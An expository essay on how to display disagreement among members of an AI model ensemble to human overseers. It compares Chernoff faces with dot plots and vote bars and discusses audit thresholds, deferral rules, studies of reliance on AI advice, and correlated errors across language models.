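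Nelson and colleagues found that people answered questions about one part of a face faster than questions about the whole face, while the reverse was true for crosses and circles. If people naturally combined a face's features into one impression, questions about the whole should have been easier. In a later review, Nelson describes the conflict between studies on this point as unresolved. People may not need a single overall impression to group faces, since they can sort them by resemblance without being able to say what any face's features mean together.

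Seven years later, *An Empirical Evaluation of Chernoff Faces, Star Glyphs, and Spatial Visualisations* (Lee, Reilly and Butavicius, 2003) tested displays of binary data, in which every variable is yes or no. An ensemble produces such data when each member ticks findings on a list. People answered questions using faces, star glyphs or one of two spatial layouts, which place similar objects close together. Both glyphs led to slow, inaccurate answers and low confidence, although Fuchs and colleagues count the study as a win for the star glyph over the face.

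People were faster and more confident with both spatial layouts, but they were accurate only with the one that measured similarity by common features, which both objects share. The other layout used distinctive features, which only one of the two objects has. Suppose models A and B both report a tumour, a fracture and fluid, and B also reports an enlarged heart. Model C reports only fluid, and model D reports nothing. A and B differ on one finding, as do C and D, so counting distinctive features places both pairs equally close together. Counting common features places A and B closer together than C and D, because A and B share three findings while C and D share none.

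This is a problem for a designer because the misleading layout counts the findings on which two models differ, which is also the obvious way to measure their disagreement. The participants weren't judging disagreement among models, so the problem may not carry over. But the result is a reason not to take viewers' confidence as a sign that a display works, and an overseer who is slow and hesitant may at least check the numbers.

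*Visualizations of binary data* (Lee, Butavicius and Reilly, 2003), a longer report on the project, adds an experiment that compares visualisations with a table of the raw data. People were faster, more confident and more accurate with an appropriate visualisation than with the table. Results from the first experiment suggest that faces would not be appropriate for such questions.

### A smile for uncertainty

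Software developers still offer Chernoff faces. The package ggincerta, for the statistical programming language R, maps estimates together with their uncertainty, and can put a cartoon face in each region whose smile shows how uncertain the estimate is. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) present the package in *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics*, where they write that the perceptual effectiveness of Chernoff faces "remains contested". They cite the search experiment by Morris and colleagues, and say that their own examples don't establish which display suits which task.

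Glyphs are useful on maps because geography already determines each region's position and area, so neither can show anything else. The overseer of an ensemble usually has no map and can use position to show the data. Using the curve of a mouth instead means choosing the fifth-ranked encoding over the first in Cleveland and McGill's ranking of how accurately people read graphs.

The package's other displays may be more useful to copy. A pixel map divides each region into small cells and fills them with values drawn at random from the estimate's probability distribution, so an uncertain region looks speckled. An ensemble wouldn't need random values, since each cell could show one member's actual output. But Ma and colleagues observe that the broad pattern of uncertainty is hard to see on such a map. They also warn that viewers may overlook uncertainty in a separate plot, which is a reason to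 show disagreement next to the ensemble's answer.

Some mapmakers support using the whole face to show one number. Nelson quotes a 2005 suggestion by Montello and Gray to use faces to show how much people like each region, because viewers grasp positive and negative expressions quickly. Unlike liking a place, agreement among models is not positive by definition, since the models may all be wrong.

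### One ensemble drawn in three ways

Suppose ten models, A to J, each estimate the probability that an X-ray shows a tumour and the probability that it shows a fracture. A probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes" vote. In each model's face, the mouth represents the tumour probability and the eyes represent the fracture probability. This sketch rounds each mouth to a smile, a straight line or a frown, and each pair of eyes to small or large.

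```
DOT PLOTS

Probability of a tumour
                                    I
                               F    G
                               C    D
      J              H         B    A    E
0.0  0.1  0.2  0.3  0.4  0.5  0.6  0.7  0.8  0.9  1.0

Probability of a fracture
           J
      I    H
      F    E
      D    C
      A    B                             G
0.0  0.1  0.2  0.3  0.4  0.5  0.6  0.7  0.8  0.9  1.0

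VOTE BARS

Tumour      yes ########    no ##
Fracture    yes #           no #########

FACES

  A      B      C      D      E      F      G      H      I      J
 . .    . .    . .    . .    . .    . .    O O    . .    . .    . .
 \_/    ---    ---    \_/    \_/    ---    \_/    ---    \_/    /-\
```

The dot plots are the best of the three for judging how large the disagreement is. They show that the members' probabilities are about equally scattered in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for the tumour and 0.20 for the fracture, and a viewer can check this against the scale. The vote bars make the tumour look nearly twice as divided, because 36% of pairs disagree on it and only 20% on the fracture. This comparison is right if only the final labels matter, but it treats H at 0.4 and J at 0.1 as the same vote, although H is closer to B at 0.6 than to J. Faces give a quick impression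 that something is wrong, but how divided the members look depends on the weights of the mouth and eyes.

An overseer can find the dissenter in each dot plot by looking for the isolated letter, J for the tumour and G for the fracture. Plain vote bars don't identify individual models, though a designer can build them from labelled symbols, as AI-Spectra does with its robots. The faces also reveal J and G, and searching only ten of them should be quick. Searching fifty faces would be less convenient, while an outlier in a dot plot of fifty models would still stand apart from the main cluster.

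The dot plots and vote bars also label each variable, so the overseer can see which one is in dispute. With the faces, the overseer has to remember that large eyes mean a probable fracture. A legend solves this for two variables, but looking up nine would remove much of the speed that makes faces attractive.

The dot plots look like the better choice for all three tasks in this example. This is an inference from the general experiments, since none of the studies above tested the displays on ensembles.

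### What faces add when there are many variables

Faces keep each member's outputs together, an advantage that this small example barely shows. To learn whether G is unusual in other ways, a reader of the dot plots has to find G again in the other plot, while G's face shows at once that it has the same smile as A and D. With nine variables, ten members would need nine plots containing 90 letters, and following one member through them would be slow. That task is much closer to the one in the 1976 experiment, where faces did well.

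An overseer might use such a display to see whether the models form groups. If four of ten models have similar faces across many variables and cases, they may share training data or a design, and their votes may deserve less weight than four independent ones. A program can also calculate these groups, but Chernoff drew faces to look at the data before choosing a technique.

Nelson reports that Bruckner, after using Chernoff faces in a cluster analysis in 1978, concluded that they were useful for exploring data but not for making final decisions. By that distinction, faces would suit a developer studying how the members of an ensemble relate to one another better than an overseer deciding whether to accept or reject an X-ray reading.

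Tanaka and Farah's results suggest that faces might also be easier to remember than other glyphs. But a face that displays a model's outputs changes with every case, so the overseer has little to learn. A name or number under the face would identify the model more reliably.

Appeal is harder to assess. Nelson writes that people seem to either love or hate Chernoff faces, and that many dislike a well-known 1977 map of Los Angeles because its faces attach emotions to social data. An overseer who enjoys a display may look at it more often, which would help during dull work. But Fuchs and colleagues cite four papers in which people didn't always perform best with the designs they preferred, so asking overseers which display they like isn't a reliable way for an organisation to choose between faces and dot plots.

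## What a safety audit needs from a display of disagreement

A display that people read well in an experiment may still fail in a safety audit, a planned review of whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The overseer has to catch the cases that matter, apply the same threshold throughout, and leave a record that another person can check.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but *AI CHAOS!* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) notes that well-defined methods for carrying out this duty are lacking. The paper describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person who is prepared and empowered to monitor an AI system and intervene, so that its risks fall substantially. It warns that poorly designed oversight can create a false sense of safety, and a screen full of smiling faces could easily do that.

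### Catching the cases that matter

Suppose the models in an ensemble disagree on 200 X-rays, 100 times about a fracture and 100 times about a tumour. The designer has represented fractures with a facial feature that viewers notice easily and tumours with one they often overlook. The overseer notices 95% of the disagreements about fractures and 70% of those about tumours (both rates are invented).

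| Mapping | Fracture splits missed | Tumour splits missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture on the strong feature, tumour on the weak one | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Tumour on the strong feature, fracture on the weak one | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The mapping determines which kind of risk the overseer overlooks, but the total number missed is 35 either way. An audit should therefore report a detection rate for each variable, because the overall rate of 82.5% doesn't show which kind of risk is being missed.

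Whoever assigns variables to facial features can influence how much disagreement viewers notice. A company that wanted to play down its models' disagreement about tumours could assign that variable to a less noticeable feature, such as eyebrow height, and defend the choice as a matter of layout. A designer who assigns features at random can do the same by accident. A reasonable precaution is for someone other than the developer to choose the mapping before anyone knows which variables the models disagree on.

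A second overseer helps more if they use a different mapping from the first. If two people review the 200 cases with the same mapping, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 of the fracture splits and 0.30 × 0.30 of the tumour splits, or about 9 cases. If one of them uses the swapped mapping, both miss 0.05 × 0.30 of each kind, or 3 cases in all. Both totals assume their misses are unrelated, which is optimistic, since fatigue or a cluttered screen can affect both people. The overseers would also need different legends, and could confuse each other when they discuss a case.

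An organisation can easily measure the real detection rates by slipping in cases with known splits and counting how many the overseer finds. With 50 such cases per variable, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points for a true rate of 95% and 6 for a true rate of 70%, so a gap as large as the one in the example would be hard to miss.

### The same threshold for every case

An audit should treat the same amount of disagreement the same way, whoever is on duty. This is hard when people judge faces by eye, because they give different weight to different facial features and demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. A calculated score with a written cut-off avoids both problems, but the cut-off has to suit the number of models in the ensemble.

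Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel of AI advisers will look divided even when nothing is wrong with it. Each of K advisers independently answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability p, or wrong with probability q = 1 − p. A visible split means at least two votes on each side:

probability of a split = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

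The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. For advisers who are right 90% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Members | Cases with at least two votes on each side | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 61% | Over 99.999% |
| 50 | 97% | Almost always |

Suppose an organisation escalates every case with two or more dissenters. If it expands its ensemble from 5 members to 20, it will escalate 61% of cases instead of 8%, even though the majority has become more reliable. A cut-off stated as a share of the members also depends on ensemble size. Escalating cases where at least a fifth dissent would flag 41% of cases with 5 members, 26% with 10 and 13% with 20. The organisation has to reset either cut-off whenever the ensemble changes size.

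A better cut-off might use the chance that the majority is wrong. Under the same assumptions, and if yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand, this depends only on the margin, the number of votes by which the majority wins:

probability that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^margin)

If five models are each right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 4–1 vote 93%. A 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one model. An overseer who wants at least 90% reliability should therefore escalate 3–2 votes but not 4–1 votes. This rule is easy to apply to a vote count but much harder to apply to an impression of five faces. Real models share errors, so these percentages are too favourable.

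### Deferring cases by a written rule

Software can decide whether to escalate a case. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical images that learns when an ensemble should withhold its answer and pass the case to a human expert. A small extra network takes two numbers for each image, the highest probability in the ensemble's average prediction and the entropy of that average. The network learns from the ensemble's right and wrong answers on held-out images to estimate the probability of an error. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, an expert takes the case.

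The threshold comes from stated goals. The program picks the value that minimises

w₁ × shortfall from the target accuracy + w₂ × distance from the target deferral rate + w₃ × calibration error

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each goal matters. In the experiments, the targets were 99% accuracy on the cases the system kept and a deferral rate of 5%. Another person can read these targets, question them and run the calculation again. Nobody can do that with an overseer's sense that some faces looked too different.

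Across 12 sets of medical images, the method reduced a standard measure of the errors left at different deferral rates by an average of 68.2% compared with an ordinary ensemble. The gain at the threshold it chose could be much smaller. The published percentages for scans for bleeding in the brain imply a test set of 324. The ordinary five-member ensemble deferred 15 scans and got 16 of the other 309 wrong. The new method deferred 24 and got about 14 of the other 300 wrong, so it missed both targets.

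The method also makes less use of disagreement than its description suggests. Nguyen Hong and colleagues call the entropy of the average prediction a measure of disagreement, but it can be just as high when every model is unsure as when the models disagree. On a yes-or-no question, the highest average probability determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. They criticise simple confidence thresholds because these can miss cases where all the models are confidently wrong. Their own network has the same weakness, since five models that give 0.99 to the wrong label produce the same two numbers as five that give 0.99 to the right one.

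A rule like this could still take over sorting cases. The expert who receives a deferred case then has to find out what the models disagree about, and a display could help.

### A record that another person can check

A second auditor may need to find out months later why the overseer accepted a case, and a saved picture of the faces isn't enough for that. Suppose the picture shows four faces with identical mouths and slightly different eyebrows, next to the note "models agree". The second auditor may think the eyebrows differ a lot, and can't tell from the picture who is right. If the record also contains the four tumour probabilities, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the auditor can see that the models split 2–2 and that the note is wrong.

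The audit record should contain every model's output, the measure of disagreement, the cut-off and the overseer's decision. If the overseer used faces, the record should also contain the mapping and the limits of each feature. An auditor could then find, for instance, that the eyebrows displayed most of the disagreements the overseer missed, which would suggest that the display, rather than carelessness, was the cause.

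A record of what the overseer thought before seeing the models' answers is also useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the overseer weighed the evidence or just followed the majority. Some experiments on AI advice use this procedure, and their results suggest that noticing a split is only part of the overseer's problem.

### Separate forecasts or one summary

Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested whether people decide differently when they see every model's answer. They asked 309 Americans to use real forecasts of COVID-19 cases to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child to school. The friends would accept up to 300 new cases per 100,000 people. One group saw ten separate forecasts, another saw a single forecast made from their medians, and a third saw both.

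| Display | Advised sending the child to school | Average width of the range people expected (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 37.5% | 414 |
| Median forecast | 49.0% | 256 |
| Both | 55.4% | 305 |

Two of the ten forecasts reached unusually high values, and these outliers seem to have made people more cautious. This is an inference, because the experiment never removed them. A follow-up with 316 people and a decision about flu vaccination gives it some support. When the researchers sorted the forecasts by the width of their ranges, which made the outliers more prominent, people expected a range 839 wide on average, compared with 657 when the order was random. However, their advice didn't differ significantly between the two orders.

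People who glance at a crowd of faces tend to discount the odd ones, but the people who studied these charts seem to have given the odd forecasts extra weight. An overseer could therefore underreact to an outlying model shown as a face and overreact to the same model shown on a chart.

The order of the displays mattered too. When the researchers added the missing display, the groups' estimates became similar, but the people who had started with the separate forecasts remained more cautious, with only 36.5% advising school. Yang and colleagues recommend showing the individual forecasts and the summary together by default. For an audit, this would mean showing the ensemble's answer next to the members' outputs from the start.

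### What a second opinion changes

Disagreement may make people more cautious without helping them work out which model is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge, with advice from an AI model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice but more likely to reject its correct advice. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

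The published regression implies that, for a typical participant and review, people without a second opinion followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. When a second opinion that usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, these rates fell to 67% and 55%. Both rates fell by similar amounts, so people became little better at telling good advice from bad.

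In a second experiment, with 516 people, it made no significant difference whether participants were told that the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. In a third, 336 people could request a second opinion. Those who did so followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. These participants chose to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

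*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) suggests that reasons for dissent are useful. It found that people trying to spot fake reviews were less likely to over-rely on a model's prediction when they saw an explanation arguing against it. A Chernoff face can show that a model dissents, but it doesn't give the argument for that dissent.

### Panels of three and five models

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment with something closer to an ensemble. In it, 260 people each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They gave their own answer, saw the predictions of one, three or five AI models with short explanations, and then answered again. All the models were exactly 70% accurate on the test cases but made different mistakes.

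Participants did better with three models than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task. How often participants changed their minds depended strongly on how the models voted. The table gives the share of initial disagreements in which participants switched to the majority's answer.

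| Vote of the five models | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting model significantly reduced how often participants switched answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. Dissent also helped participants keep correct answers. When three models wrongly agreed about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. After a 3–2 vote, however, participants were no more accurate than before they saw any advice, and their confidence fell on two of the three tasks.

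These results make it more serious when a display hides a dissenter. If a 4–1 vote looks like a 5–0 vote because the difference appears in a facial feature that is hard to notice, the overseer may defer to the models as if they were unanimous.

Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether a human appearance adds to the pressure. They showed another 88 people three AI advisers with photographs of faces, names and a conversational style. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from the plain version, so a human appearance doesn't necessarily make people rely more on AI advisers. But the photographs stayed the same whatever the models predicted, so we can't infer much from this experiment about Chernoff faces, whose expressions change with the predictions.

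### Agreement as a persuasive signal

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for a display of agreement. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with the help of an overall verdict from an AI model. Half of them also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

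| The two separate verdicts | Visible to participants? | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, while visible disagreement had almost no effect. Accuracy on the agreeing cases still rose by 3.8 points, because most of the advice was right. For an audit, that average can be misleading. Out of 1,000 agreeing cases, the display would prevent about 69 needless overrides and let about 31 more errors through. If accepting an error does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a needless override, the display does more harm than good. The ratio is probably far higher when the error is a missed tumour and the needless override leads to an unnecessary second reading.

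Each group of cars in the study included only eight with wrong advice. All the verdicts came from the same model, so the study tested one model given different information instead of a real ensemble. Nobody told participants what disagreement meant. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This might help, but overseers would soon learn that a missing display means agreement.

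The car-buying result also seems to conflict with the film-review result, where disagreement clearly reduced trust. This may be because the second opinion in the film-review study came from an apparently separate adviser, while the car buyers saw two parts of one system that had already reached an overall verdict. A display with one face per model looks more like a set of separate advisers, so the dissenting models may get more attention.

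Trusting agreement is sometimes right. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from AI systems. The systems agreed in 55% of the 682 eligible cases, and revised answers that followed this agreement were always right. When the systems disagreed, teams underused correct suggestions. An overseer therefore needs to know how reliable agreement has been on similar cases. No picture of the current votes, including Chernoff faces, can show this.

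### Identical faces and shared errors

Even a display that people read perfectly can't reveal errors that the members share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

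Some wrong options would tempt anyone, so models can be expected to share more errors than random picking would produce. But the models' characteristics also mattered. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So an organisation can't assume that buying from several suppliers gives it independent opinions.

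*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for how often two models fail together, which the 60% figure leaves out. It divides the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by all the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, miss 10 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer on 6. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 6 of 10 errors, or 60%. By the newer measure, the result is 6 of 30, or 20%. An auditor would want both figures, since the newer one gives a better idea of how many errors comparing the two models would miss.

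Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors vary equally, the variance of their average is

(1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 = 0.85

times that of one model. Averaging three independent models would reduce the variance by 67%, but averaging these three reduces it by only 15%.

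Adding models to a panel doesn't necessarily prevent the majority from being wrong, but dissent can help an auditor find its mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The majority was therefore wrong on 15.7% of the questions and all the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one dissenter had the right answer in about nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes.

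This is a good reason to show lone dissenters clearly, although the overseer still has to work out when to believe them. It also shows why a small ensemble is riskier, since a group of three of those 15 models would often have left out the one that answered correctly.

### Checking the cases that look safe

A simple model shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose five members are each right 90% of the time. In a share c of the cases, they all give the same answer for the same reason, and in the rest they answer independently. Then

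probability that all five are wrong = c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.1⁵

With c = 0, this happens once in 100,000 cases. With c = 0.2, an invented value, it happens in 2% of cases, or about 2,000 times as often, even though no member is less accurate. At that value, the members would be unanimous in about 6,720 of 10,000 cases, and wrong in 200 of those.

The frequency of splits can help an auditor judge whether the members are independent. If they were, at least one would dissent in 41% of cases. With c = 0.2, this falls to 33%. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortage a "dissent deficit" if it remains after adjusting for other causes, such as easy questions and members of unequal accuracy. Unusually few disagreements in a display may therefore be a reason for more checks.

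Sending an expert only the cases where the models disagree would miss all 200 errors. Lockfisch and colleagues found shared errors on X-rays that remained even when they let an ensemble answer only if every member agreed.

An audit can look for these errors by having an expert judge a random sample of unanimous cases without seeing the models' answers. In the example, 3% of the unanimous cases are wrong, so a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the expert finds none, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. At 10,000 cases a day, that could still mean up to 200 errors a day among the faces that look most alike.
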